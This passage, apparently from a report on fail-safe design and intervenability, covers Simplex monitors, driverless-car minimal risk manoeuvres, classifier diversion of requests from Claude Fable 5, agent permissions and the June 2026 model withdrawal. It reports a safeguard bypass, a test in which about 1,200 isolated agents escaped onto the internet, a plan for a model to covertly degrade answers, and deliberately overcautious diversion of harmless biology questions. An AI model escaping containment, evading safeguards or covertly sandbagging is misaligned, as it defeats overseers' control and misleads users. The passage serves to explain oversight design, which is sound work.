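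Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the architecture on a small rover in a corridor. A neural network drives the rover using a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Every 100 milliseconds, a safety monitor checks the distances ahead and to each side. As obstacles get closer, it limits the speed first to 1.5 and then to 1 metre per second. If they get closer still, the rover stops, and a human operator must acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again.

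When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved along the corridor, but the monitor repeatedly limited its speed, and the rover reached the end without a safety stop. These demonstrations, on a course of about 20 metres, show that the mechanism works but not how often it would fail.

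Sha lists three conditions for such a system. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple part, the simple part must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. Nesti and colleagues address the first by running the network and the monitor in separate virtual machines on one chip, where only the network's side has internet access. For the second, they timed 10,000 cycles on another machine, a balancing pendulum. The slowest cycle, including the neural network, took 3.98 of the available 4 milliseconds. The monitoring and switching steps took only a few microseconds each, and the system also switches if the network's output is late.

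Simplex can thus handle bad commands whether they come from poor training, an attack or a delay. Its safe state is any condition that the trusted controller can keep safe. The main assumption is that the decision module has accurate information about the machine's state. The rover shows how this could fail. Its network and monitor get their distances from the same lidar, so if the laser passes through a sheet of clear plastic, neither will react. Nesti and colleagues still had good reasons to prefer lidar to a camera for the monitor, since lidar measures distance directly and needs no learned model to interpret the result.

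### Stopping a driverless car

A warehouse robot can usually stop where it is, but a car has to find a suitable place. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls the resulting state a "minimal risk condition". The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) summarises the definition as a condition to which a user or the automated system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when it can't or shouldn't complete a trip. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (March 2022 wording), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, specifies a "stable, stopped condition". The car reaches it through a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as braking in its lane or pulling over.

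The manoeuvre covers faults in the car, departures from its operational design domain and, according to *Automated vehicles* (2026), events that the designers didn't consider. Who has to carry it out depends on the level of automation. A Level 3 system drives by itself under certain conditions, but a person has to be ready to take over. J3016, as reproduced in Connected Automated Driving's *dynamic driving task fallback*, allows such a system to pull over by itself when there is a free shoulder, but doesn't require it to do so every time. A Level 4 system can't rely on a person and has to reach a minimal risk condition whenever one is needed within its domain.

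The term "minimal risk condition" is ambiguous. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes between a stable condition that is reasonable for the vehicle and its location, regardless of what its automated system can currently do, and the condition the system actually reaches. A car stopped on a wide shoulder with its hazard lights on meets both definitions. If a car's steering fails and it stops in the fast lane, that may be the safest option available, but by the first definition the system has failed. A minimal risk condition is therefore not always safe, because the least dangerous option may still be too dangerous.

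Pulling over usually leaves the car in a safer place than stopping in its lane, but it requires more working equipment. *Automated vehicles* describes the hard shoulder as usually the least risky place to stop, while a stop in a motorway lane is usually not considered safe. Stopping in the lane is less risky in a town or on a country road than on a motorway. To pull over, the car has to detect traffic beside and behind it, change lanes and recognise a free stretch of shoulder, whereas an in-lane stop requires mainly braking and enough steering to follow the lane.

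The choice therefore depends on both the risk of reaching the stopping place and the risk of waiting there. Suppose a car with a damaged side sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing as it moves to the shoulder and a 1 in 200 chance of crashing if it waits in its lane. If waiting on the shoulder adds little risk, the car should move over. In BSI's examples, a car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway may drive to the hard shoulder, stop gently and turn on its hazard lights, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar may halt immediately.

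The standard ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) classifies manoeuvres as traffic-lane or road-shoulder stops and gives principles for choosing between them. Its test procedures cover only the two simplest types, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. It also does not cover how to detect that a manoeuvre is needed, so a car could pass the tests and still fail to detect that it should stop.

All of this assumes that the car still has enough information about its surroundings to compare the options. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that braking without analysing the environment doesn't count as a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if the car happens to end up somewhere safe. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) identifies a more basic assumption, that a vehicle which moves less is less likely to have an accident. This is usually reasonable, but not when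 the stationary vehicle is itself the hazard. The industry was still working on its vocabulary for such cases in December 2025, when SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025) proposed a classification of the ways a driverless vehicle can be stopped.

### Diverting requests to a weaker model

The danger from a language model often comes from what people do with its answers. The usual fallback is to refuse dangerous questions. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic introduced another fallback with Claude Fable 5, a model capable enough at hacking and biology that the company worried about misuse.

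Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5. If they flag a request as involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competitor, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the system tells the user. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. It considered an answer from Opus 4.8 far better for users than an outright refusal.

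Diverting requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 resembles Simplex, which also has a powerful component, a more limited one and a switch between them. But Simplex's trusted controller is safe because engineers have verified it, while Opus 4.8 is safer because it is less able to help someone build a weapon. Another difference is that Fable 5 may be working perfectly when a classifier diverts a request, so under ISO/IEC's distinction the diversion is closer to an operational constraint than to a fail-safe. The safe state is an answer that gives little dangerous help, and the design assumes that the weaker model can't provide such help and that the classifier recognises dangerous requests.

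Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers divert even though they are very likely harmless. The reasoning behind Chow's rule helps explain why. If helping an attacker would be 10,000 times as bad as diverting a request, the system should divert any request with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attack. The actual ratio is unknown, but a potentially catastrophic harm justifies a very low threshold.

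At launch, the classifiers diverted almost all questions about biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" got a reply from the weaker model. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should flag and retrained it, which reduced biology-related diversions by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.2 continued the narrowing in November, with about 55 percent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early tests, according to Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*.

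Anthropic originally planned for Fable 5 to give deliberately worse answers to requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. Researchers objected, and Understanding AI reports that the day after the launch, the company switched to openly diverting these requests to a weaker model. The change was safer as well as more courteous, because users who know that a weaker model has answered can check the result or look elsewhere. Without that notice, they would struggle to tell a deliberately degraded answer from an ordinary mistake.

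*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model, citing a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The company argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, but it trained a new classifier to block it before restoring worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

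Developers who use Fable 5 in their own products get a different default. Anthropic's developer guide, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, explains that a flagged request ends in a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback. Developers can list up to three models, which the system tries in order, or use the model Anthropic recommends for that type of request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, some types have no recommended fallback, so the refusal stands. It also stands if the fallback model is overloaded. Fable 5 therefore doesn't answer the dangerous question even when the fallback fails.

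Only a classifier's decision triggers this fallback. If Fable 5 is overloaded, the developer gets an error message, even if a weaker model is available. The model can also refuse on its own. Anthropic notes that this kind of refusal arrives as ordinary text, without the code that marks a classifier's refusal. A program that checks only for the code will treat "I can't help with that" as a successful answer.

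### Limits on an agent's actions

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools, for example by editing files, running programs or sending emails. Designers limit what it can do while it works, because it may already have deleted something by the time a filter checks its final answer.

One method is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of denying access by default. An agent fixing a bug might have permission to read the code and edit a copy of it. If it tries anything else, such as deleting a customer database, the system stays safe by not acting, either refusing outright or waiting for a person's approval. Because the designer lists only the permitted actions, the rule also covers harmful ones that nobody foresaw. Sha's sorting program works the same way, since it can rearrange the items but not change them.

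The method assumes that the agent can't combine permitted actions to achieve a forbidden result. An agent that is forbidden to delete files but can write and run any program can write one that deletes them, unless the same restrictions apply to that program. The method also assumes that the agent can't get past the restrictions, which is harder to ensure as agents become more capable. Perez describes an internal OpenAI test in July 2026, run with reduced safeguards, in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and broke out onto the internet.

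A permitted action can still be a mistake, so some designs also check individual proposals. *GURU* applies the Simplex architecture to a hierarchy of agents for engineering and operations. The learned agents are the advanced part, established and validated software is the trusted part, and a rules engine decides between them. This design suits tasks such as calculating a trajectory, for which validated software exists. It is harder to apply to writing emails, because no simple program can check whether an email is sensible.

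Time limits stop an agent that hangs, repeats itself or takes too long to be useful. They work only if the designer knows roughly how long the task should take and the agent can safely stop halfway, which it often can't. An agent moving customer records, for example, may run out of time after deleting the old records but before saving the new ones.

Rollback deals with such half-finished work by restoring a copy saved before the task began. It can also repair damage that nobody noticed at the time. Nesti and colleagues describe a version for the rover's computer. The software that separates the two virtual machines can shut down one that behaves abnormally and restore a trusted backup. Because this software runs outside the virtual machines, malicious code inside one can't tamper with it. Anthropic's instructions to developers include a smaller rollback, which is to discard the partial text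 if a classifier interrupts an answer and no other model takes over.

A rollback returns the system to the last version known to be good. This requires a sound backup that the agent can't alter, and someone or something has to detect the damage before newer backups replace the good one. The effects must also be reversible. Restoring a database doesn't recall an email or a payment that the agent has already sent, so the designer has to add a check before such actions, for example by holding each payment until a person approves it.

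## What intervenability means

ISO/IEC 25059 (ISO/IEC, 2023), an international standard on the quality of AI systems, defines intervenability as the degree to which an operator can intervene in a running system "in a timely manner to prevent harm or hazard". Holding an agent's payments until a person approves them depends on this quality. Unlike a time limit or a rollback, it works only if someone looks at each payment and can stop it.

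In a draft of the standard, ISO/IEC (2022) explain that the operator must be able to observe the system's state and move it from an unsafe state to a safe one. arc42 quotes the same explanation as part of the standard. The warehouse robot's supervisor therefore needs some sign that the camera has failed as well as a button that stops the robot. If the robot looks the same whether or not its camera is working, the supervisor may not press the button until the robot has hit something.

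The draft also makes the extent of intervenability depend on the scenarios in which people may use the system. A robot with a stop button is easy to stop during the day shift, when a supervisor is a few steps away, and nearly impossible to stop at night, when the only person in the building is asleep. A buyer therefore can't tell from the data sheet alone how intervenable a robot will be. ISO/IEC seem to have been unsure how to classify intervenability. The draft listed its definition under "quality in use", which ISO/IEC describe as the practical perspective on quality, while the published standard lists it under product quality, the technical perspective.

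The phrase "harm or hazard" allows two deadlines for intervening. Once the robot is driving blind, the hazard already exists and the supervisor can only prevent the harm. To prevent the hazard, the supervisor would have had to act earlier, perhaps by taking the robot out of service when its picture first flickered. Meeting either deadline satisfies the definition, but a designer has to decide which one the operator should be able to meet.

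### User controllability and operability

The same standard includes a quality called user controllability, the degree to which a user can appropriately intervene in an AI system in time. The standard notes that control is helpful when unexpected behaviour could have negative consequences, but the definition doesn't mention harm, and the quality covers interventions made for any purpose.

Someone using a chatbot can interrupt a long answer, correct a misunderstanding or ask for a shorter version. These are forms of user controllability, and they do very little to prevent harm. A criminal who gets the chatbot to write malicious software may have excellent control over it, and preventing the harm then depends on someone else being able to cut off the criminal's access. In a car with driver assistance, the user and the operator are usually the same person, so user controllability and intervenability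 are harder to tell apart.

"Timely" also means different things in the two definitions. A response may be timely for user controllability if it comes before the user gets annoyed, but for intervenability it has to come before the harm occurs.

A second edition was still in draft when voting closed in March 2026. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), the European version of the draft, keeps both definitions but explains user controllability in terms of ISO/IEC's broader term "controller". It also classifies intervenability under security but fail safe under safety. Security in these standards mainly concerns who has access to information and data, so it is an odd category for a quality defined by harm. One possible reason is that an unauthorized person could do harm with an operator's controls, but the draft's definitions don't mention this.

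The standard also includes operability, which is how easy a system is to operate and control. ISO/IEC's 2022 draft describes intervenability as more fundamental than operability. A machine whose only stop control is a stiff lever behind a cabinet has poor operability, but an operator who can reach the lever in time can still prevent an accident. In practice the two qualities overlap, because finding and pulling the lever takes time that the operator may not have.

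### Control points and transfer of control

The ISO/IEC (2024) specification on controllability lists the parts that an intervention needs. One is a control point, a part of the system's interface through which someone can act on it. It can be a physical switch, a software function or a component that receives signals. The warehouse robot might have all three: a red button on its side, a pause function in the fleet software and a radio receiver for remote commands.

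The span of control is the set of control points that serve a particular purpose. To stop a robot that is driving while it lifts a pallet, the supervisor needs control over both the wheels and the lift. A supervisor who uses a pause function designed to halt only the wheels has used the wrong span, even if the function works correctly.

An operator can also intervene through ordinary functions that weren't designed for intervention. For example, the supervisor might get the robot out of a crowded aisle by sending it to its charging station. This is useful when no special control exists, but it depends on the software that handles ordinary jobs, which may be what has failed.

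Some interventions require a person to take over from the automation. ISO/IEC call taking over a set of control points "engagement" and releasing them "disengagement". Together they make up a transfer of control. The transfer doesn't itself change what the machine does. A remote driver who takes over a delivery robot gains the ability to steer it, but she still has to send a command. Her engagement can include a confirmation, to both her and the software, of who is in control. Without one, the software may release the steering while she still thinks it is driving.

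Control also takes time, space, energy and materials, and it affects the surroundings. An emergency stop might block an aisle for ten minutes and leave a lorry waiting at the loading dock. ISO/IEC consider separately what it takes to transfer control. For the remote driver, that includes the seconds she needs to look at the camera feeds and work out where the robot is.

After an operator gives a command, the system still has to move to a new state. ISO/IEC divide this move into launching, in which the system starts the necessary internal operations, and adaptation, in which it adjusts to the effects on its surroundings. For example, when a supervisor presses a robot's stop button, the robot applies its brakes, but a tall load may sway for a moment before everything is still. If the move fails, the system may return to its original state and try again. This is reasonable for many software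 tasks, but it prolongs the danger if the original state was unsafe.

The operator has to know what the system is doing before choosing a command. ISO/IEC describe three ways of finding out: querying the system for its current values, receiving signals that it sends, and watching its physical behaviour. The supervisor can call up the robot's status on a screen, notice a warning light or see the robot heading for a shelf. Watching is often the most reliable, since it doesn't depend on data from the robot. An AI agent that works only on files and databases usually has no physical behaviour to watch, so the operator has to rely on records and messages.

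ISO/IEC also recommend that designers choose states that last long enough for someone to test and act on them. A warning state that lasts half a second is too short for a human operator.

### How much time the operator has

The definition doesn't put a number on "timely", but a condition follows from its purpose. The operator has to notice the problem, decide what to do and give a command, and the system then has to reach a safe state. All of this must take less time than the harm does:

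t_notice + t_decide + t_command + t_safe < t_harm

Time on both sides is measured from when the problem begins. If the operator must first take over from the automation, t_command includes the time for that transfer.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps into the road. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to notice, decide and press the brake pedal, and the car then slows at 7 metres per second squared, a plausible figure for hard braking on a dry road. The distance it needs is

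v × t + v² / (2a) = 20.8 + 13.8 ≈ 35 metres

where v is the speed, t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration. If the pedestrian is 40 metres away, the car stops with about 5 metres to spare. At 30 metres it hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h, and at 20 metres it hits at full speed, because the driver hasn't yet touched the brakes.

The time condition is stricter than it needs to be here. From the pedestrian's first step, the car takes about 3.5 seconds to stop, although without braking it would cover the 40 metres in 2.9 seconds. The pedestrian is safe because the car slows down as it brakes, which delays its arrival long enough for it to stop. When an intervention slows the harm, a better test is whether the command comes before the last moment at which it can work. At 40 metres, the driver has 1.9 seconds to start braking before the car is too close to stop, and brakes after 1.5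 seconds.

The driver's reaction accounts for more than half of the stopping distance, though better brakes would also help. Each additional second of reaction time adds almost 14 metres. If the car were driving itself and the person needed two extra seconds to take control, the total would rise to about 62 metres.

An AI agent can finish doing harm before a person has reacted. Perez lists erasing a filesystem among the things an agent can do. Suppose an agent is tidying up a project and runs a command that deletes the wrong folder in half a second. An operator who is watching the log and reacts in 1.5 seconds will be a full second late, even if the stop button is large and works instantly.

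The designer can instead delay the harm. If the agent can only move files to a recycle bin, which the system empties after 30 days, an operator who notices a mistaken deletion the next morning can restore the files. Holding deletions for approval, as with the agent's payments, gives the operator as much time as the task allows. The agent then sometimes has to wait, and the operator has to read the requests carefully enough to spot a bad one.

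Another reason to treat intervenability as a matter of degree is that an intervention that comes too late to prevent all the harm may still prevent most of it. If the agent starts deleting a hundred folders at one per second, an operator who stops it after ten seconds saves ninety of them.

Slow harms can also leave too little time to intervene, because people may not notice them until late. Suppose a bank's model begins to reject good applicants from one part of a city. An employee could switch it off in a few minutes, but the pattern shows up only in a quarterly report, and by then hundreds of people may have been wrongly denied loans. A weekly report would help applicants far more than a faster off switch, which would save only minutes.

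### Temporary changes

Research on workplace technology uses "intervenability" for a different concept. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) describes an intervention as an exceptional change to an automated process that lasts for a limited time or applies to a single case, after which the automation resumes. A system is intervenable in this sense if its interface supports the whole range of such changes, including ending them and undoing their effects.

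Herrmann's clearest example is the brake assistant in a lorry, which is meant to prevent serious rear-end collisions. When a car joins a motorway close in front of the lorry, the assistant may brake even though the driver doesn't want it to. Some drivers therefore switch it off at these points and occasionally forget to switch it on again. The lorry then has no automatic protection when it reaches the back of a traffic jam an hour later.

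Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which it switches itself back on and signals that it has done so, so the driver doesn't have to remember to reactivate it. The lorry is still unprotected during the suspension, so if the preset time is too long, the button is hardly better than the off switch. If it is too short, the assistant may brake while the car is still merging. Herrmann doesn't report how often drivers forget or how many collisions result, so the example explains the problem but doesn't show how large it is.

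A temporary intervention differs from an emergency stop, which requires a manual restart. Herrmann argues that because restarting can be slow and expensive, people hesitate to press an emergency button and may let a faulty process continue or find an unofficial way around it. A temporary intervention gives them a quicker and cheaper option.

Intervening also differs from permanently changing the settings. Some office coffee machines have a knob that adds more water to a single cup. The next person gets the usual amount, as people who share the machine expect. If nearly everyone turns the knob, someone should change the standard setting. Similarly, if drivers suspend the brake assistant at every motorway entrance, its designers could use location data to suppress it there automatically and warn the driver.

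Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they require, mostly for planning and for dealing with the results. Each level applies to continuous processes, such as driving, and to separate decisions, such as orders in a warehouse.

| Level | What the person does | Continuous process | Separate decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the process or rejects a decision for now | Pauses automatic parking while children pass | Delays one order until a storm is over |
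| 2 | Takes over detailed control or changes a decision | Drives through a construction site | Enters special requirements in an emergency |
| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for now | Lowers the speed on a scenic road | Takes certain goods off the priority list |
| 4 | Makes a change to find out what happens | Raises an alarm threshold to see whether the alarm was needed | Avoids a route to see whether deliveries get faster |
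| 5 | Makes a change that affects a future period or future cases | Reduces garden watering for several days | Delays a type of order until a supplier updates its warranties |
| 6 | Changes several connected processes or cases | Postpones several household appliances until the sun is out | Holds an order for a court ruling although other deliveries depend on it |

A person can move between levels while dealing with a single problem. In one of Herrmann's examples, an AI system warns that a pump in a factory is about to fail. The plant operator can reject the warning, which is level 1, or raise the threshold for pressure fluctuations, which is level 3. She might also check whether the system would still have caught earlier failures with the higher threshold, which is level 4. If she has a spare pump ready, she may keep the old one running to find out whether the warning was right.

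The time condition limits which levels are useful in an emergency. A driver who sees children behind the car can interrupt the parking system but has no time to adjust its rules and study the effect. Levels 4 to 6 suit processes that take hours or days, or cases like the pump, in which someone has prepared for the worst outcome.

Even at the lower levels, the operator may be able to choose where to intervene. Suppose a self-parking car is about to roll onto the soil around a tree. Herrmann suggests that the driver could stand in front of the tree so that the sensors detect an obstacle, tell the software to change direction sooner, or trigger each change of direction with a button. The driver can choose sensibly only if she knows what has gone wrong, because a dirty camera requires a different response from software that doesn't recognise the soil as something to avoid.

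The taxonomy is best read as a list of options for designers. Its six levels come from a psychological theory about how people plan and regulate their actions, and Herrmann did no experiments to test them. Nobody has yet built a complete interface of the kind Herrmann describes, though individual features exist, such as a heating system's party mode. Testing one in a laboratory would be difficult because it is meant for exceptional problems that researchers can't easily predict or reproduce.

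Herrmann's concept of intervenability partly overlaps with ISO/IEC's. Pausing the parking system for the children fits both definitions. Slowing down to enjoy the view is an intervention for Herrmann, but it prevents no harm, so under ISO/IEC 25059 it is closer to user controllability. Pressing an emergency stop contributes to intervenability in ISO/IEC's sense, but Herrmann treats it as something else.

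The biggest practical difference is what happens after the danger seems to be over. Automatic resumption protects a driver who forgets to switch the brake assistant back on. But if a parking car resumes after 30 seconds and a child is still behind it, the same feature creates the danger. Herrmann also allows for a system that ends an intervention by itself if the intervention might be leading to danger. This could save a driver who has misjudged the traffic, but it also lets the software override an operator who may have been trying to correct the software.

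Data-protection specialists in Germany were using the word "intervenability" by about 2009, well before the AI standard. Their meaning includes people's ability to intervene in how organisations process data about them, for example by having it corrected or erased. These people rarely have access to the running system, and a correction may still be useful to them weeks later.

### Withdrawing two models in June 2026

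In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. The withdrawal shows why it matters how finely an operator can control a system. The US government had ordered Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The order took effect immediately, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so everyone lost access.

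Anthropic had other control points. It could switch off individual models, which is why Claude Opus 4.8 and the rest remained available. It could also limit access to chosen organisations, as it did when it restored Mythos 5 to an approved group in the United States before making Fable 5 available again worldwide. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that the company was already keeping its most advanced models from foreign adversaries. None of these controls could distinguish a French engineer in Texas from an American colleague in the same office who used the same company account.

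Checking users at login would not have solved the problem either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected businesses, points out that requests also reach a model through other companies' software, internal tools and autonomous agents. Anthropic may know which company sent such a request without knowing who, if anyone, typed it. The narrowest control that reliably covered every foreign national therefore covered all users.

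This made the intervention very disruptive. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The withdrawal also affected organisations using Mythos 5 to defend computer systems, and the first to regain access waited two weeks for government approval.

The sequence of events also illustrates the time condition. According to Axios, Amazon told officials on the Thursday night that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model, without success. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Carrying out the order took less than five hours, so most of the time between the report and the shutdown went into deciding. The government couldn't switch off the models itself and had to order Anthropic to do it, although Anthropic didn't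 think the findings justified a shutdown.

This does not show whether the intervention came in time, because there was no known harm that it had to prevent by a particular time. Anthropic maintained that the bypasses disclosed to it had caused no harm and that other public models could find the same software flaws. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access sooner.

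A control point for nationality would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans, but the company would have had to collect proof of nationality from an enormous number of people. It also wouldn't have stopped an American from using the same bypass. The classifier that Anthropic trained afterwards acts on the technique, whoever uses it. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often. The order took effect immediately, which left no time to train the classifier first.

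## How fail-safe design and intervenability differ

Anthropic's two responses to the Fable 5 bypass differ in much the same way as intervenability and fail-safe design. Withdrawing the model required people to act, but it would have stopped all misuse of the model. The new classifier works without anyone watching, but only against the technique it was trained to recognise.

| | Fail-safe design | Intervenability |
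|---|---|---|
| What triggers the change | A monitor, or the failure itself | An operator |
| Knowledge behind it | What the designer foresaw, perhaps years earlier | What the operator can see and understand at the time |
| Failures covered | Those the designer planned for | Any that the operator notices in time and has a control for |
| If nobody acts | The system goes into its safe state | The system carries on |
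| Responses available | Usually one, or a short preset sequence | From a single stop button to full manual control |
| How operation resumes | By itself or after a reset, depending on the design | Usually when a person decides |

The difference matters when nobody is there to intervene. If a warehouse robot's camera fails after everyone has gone home, a robot that is fail-safe against camera failure will stop, while one that is only intervenable will keep driving until it hits something.

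An equally important difference is what designers and operators know when they choose a response. A designer has months to study a failure and test the response but has to guess the circumstances, while an operator can see the circumstances but may have only seconds to think. Fail-safe design therefore works best against familiar failures, even very fast ones, and intervenability works best against slow failures, even unfamiliar ones. Both may be unable to stop a failure that is unfamiliar and fast.

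The number of responses depends on how much the operator can change. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) models an AI system as a program that sometimes pauses to ask a person something. A question is a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different final outputs, and stopping the program doesn't count as an output. If there are no real queries, the person can only let the program finish or stop it, which the paper calls trivial monitoring. If there is exactly one and its answer becomes the output, the person makes the final choice. If there can be any number, the person and the program work out the result together. In the paper's example of a route planner, a driver might accept or reject one route, choose among several, or answer a series of questions, after which the planner might suggest taking the train.

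Chiodo and colleagues favour more human involvement because it gives people more chances to notice and correct a problem, but they accept that it makes the outcome harder to predict. In an emergency, predictability may matter more. An engineer can test a robot's automatic stop repeatedly before the robot is sold, but can't test every way a supervisor might steer it out of a crowded aisle.

### Safety and security in ISO/IEC 25059

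The draft second edition of ISO/IEC 25059, published in Europe as CEN's *Software engineering* (2025), treats "fail safe" and "intervenability" as separate qualities, listing the first under safety and the second under security. A supplier who demonstrates that a robot brakes when its camera fails has not shown that a supervisor could stop it. The draft also marks intervenability as an addition for AI systems, but takes fail safe unchanged from the general standard for software and other computing products.

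Intervenability is listed under security, but its definition refers to preventing "harm or hazard", which is a matter of safety. The heading therefore doesn't show that intervenability is mainly a defence against attackers. The choice of heading may be partly historical. The first edition, ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2023), extended the 2011 version of the general standard, which had no safety heading. ISO/IEC (2023) added one in the next version. This doesn't explain why the committee chose security in the new draft, which does have a safety heading.

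Under this classification, a buyer who copies only the requirements under the safety heading into a contract would ask for a fail-safe product that warns of hazards, but not for one that an operator can stop.

### Both, one or neither

A system can have either quality without the other. Since both depend on the failure in question, a fair comparison has to name one.

The warehouse robot has both against a dead camera, since it brakes by itself and also has a stop button.

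A fuel injection pump can be fail-safe without being intervenable. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives such pumps as an example of automation that works too quickly for human oversight, so engineers set its limits in advance and enforce them in software. If the software also cuts off the fuel when a sensor fails, the pump fails safely. In a four-stroke engine running at 3,000 revolutions per minute, each cylinder needs fuel every 40 milliseconds, too often for anyone to step in between injections. The driver can still turn off the engine, so the car as a whole is intervenable.

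A bank's loan model can be intervenable without being fail-safe. Suppose an employee reviews each day's decisions and can hold back any decision letter before it is posted. If the model has rejected everyone from one district, the employee can prevent the harm. But nothing in the system reacts to the pattern, so if the employee is off sick, the letters go out. The bank could add a safe default by holding every rejection letter until someone approves it.

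When the Mars Polar Lander's legs sent false touchdown signals, its software had no fail-safe fallback and shut off the engines. Nobody on Earth could have intervened, because the fall took a few seconds and radio signals between Mars and Earth took more than ten minutes each way at the time.

### Emergency stops and dead man's switches

An emergency stop combines a human trigger with a preset response. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action trigger the stop and that the machine stay stopped until someone deliberately resets it. The reset must not restart the machine. The designer, rather than the person pressing the button, decides whether the machine loses power at once or slows down under power first. The standard requires a design that lets that person press the button without first considering the effects.

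With an emergency stop, a person does the monitor's job and the designer does the rest. It still belongs under intervenability, because the machine keeps running if nobody presses the button. ISO therefore lets designers use it to complement guards and other safety functions, but not to replace them. The button itself can be fail-safe, however. Engineers usually wire it so that pressing it breaks a circuit, so a cut wire also stops the machine.

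A dead man's switch, such as a pedal that a train driver has to hold down, engages the brakes if the driver faints and releases it. The switch is a fail-safe because nobody has to decide to stop the train, although the failure is the driver's. ISO/IEC's definition is limited to failures of the product, so it fits this case only if the driver counts as part of the system.

Manheim and Homewood describe a similar choice in a factory where a person inspects the output of an automated production line. Managers can treat the line as a machine with a person overseeing it, or treat the line and the person as a single system. The choice can affect how they run the factory, but in either case they should state clearly how the supervision works. The driver's pedal is also ambiguous, because a driver who sees a tree on the track can release the pedal on purpose, using it as an emergency stop.

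*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires something like a dead man's switch in cars that steer and control their speed by themselves on motorways. Unless the car has detected at least two signs in the last 30 seconds that the driver could take over, such as blinking and head movements, it must treat the driver as unavailable, and it gives a warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must demand that the driver take over. It normally waits at least another 10 seconds before it begins to stop by itself.

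A driver who falls asleep could therefore travel for 55 seconds before the car starts its automatic stop. At the maximum permitted speed of 130 km/h, that is about 2 kilometres. The automated system is still steering and braking for traffic during that time, which reduces the danger. But if the system has made a mistake that it can't detect, the sleeping driver won't notice it either.

### A driver as the fallback

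In these cars, the driver is also the first fallback when the automation can't continue. Under the United Nations regulation, a car that detects a failure must immediately signal the driver to take over while it keeps driving. It must intensify the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car stops with its hazard lights on, normally slowing at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

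If the car knows in advance that it will have to hand over, for instance at a motorway exit, it must make the demand early enough to stop before it gets there. With a wait of 10 seconds, it needs a distance of at least

v × 10 + v² / (2a) = 361 + 163 ≈ 524 metres

where v is the speed, here 130 km/h or 36.1 metres per second, and a is the deceleration. At 60 km/h, it needs about 200 metres.

Such a car stops by itself if the driver never responds, which makes it fail-safe against the failures it detects, provided that stopping there is safe. If it only sounded a chime and switched off its steering, its safety would depend entirely on the driver. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, it may begin to stop at once, without giving the driver 10 seconds to respond.

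Although the car enters its safe state automatically, it may not move again without deliberate manual input. The automated system switches itself off after the stop, and the driver can't reactivate it until the next time the engine starts.

Other cars have no driver to fall back on. A United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems in June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A car without a driver can still be intervenable if someone can stop it remotely, but its design can't depend on a person being in the front seat.

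### Flight-envelope protection

On some airliners, an automated system called flight-envelope protection limits what the pilots can do. Flight computers on the Airbus A330, for example, are designed to keep the pilots from raising the nose so far that the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. In ISO/IEC's terms, this is an operational constraint rather than a fail-safe. It isn't an intervention either, because no person triggers it.

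Flight-envelope protection does resemble a fail-safe in one important way, in that the designer chose the response long before the flight. This helps a pilot who pulls back too hard in a moment of confusion, but a pilot who has correctly understood a situation the designer didn't foresee may have to fight the protection.

### "A fail-safe system needs no operator"

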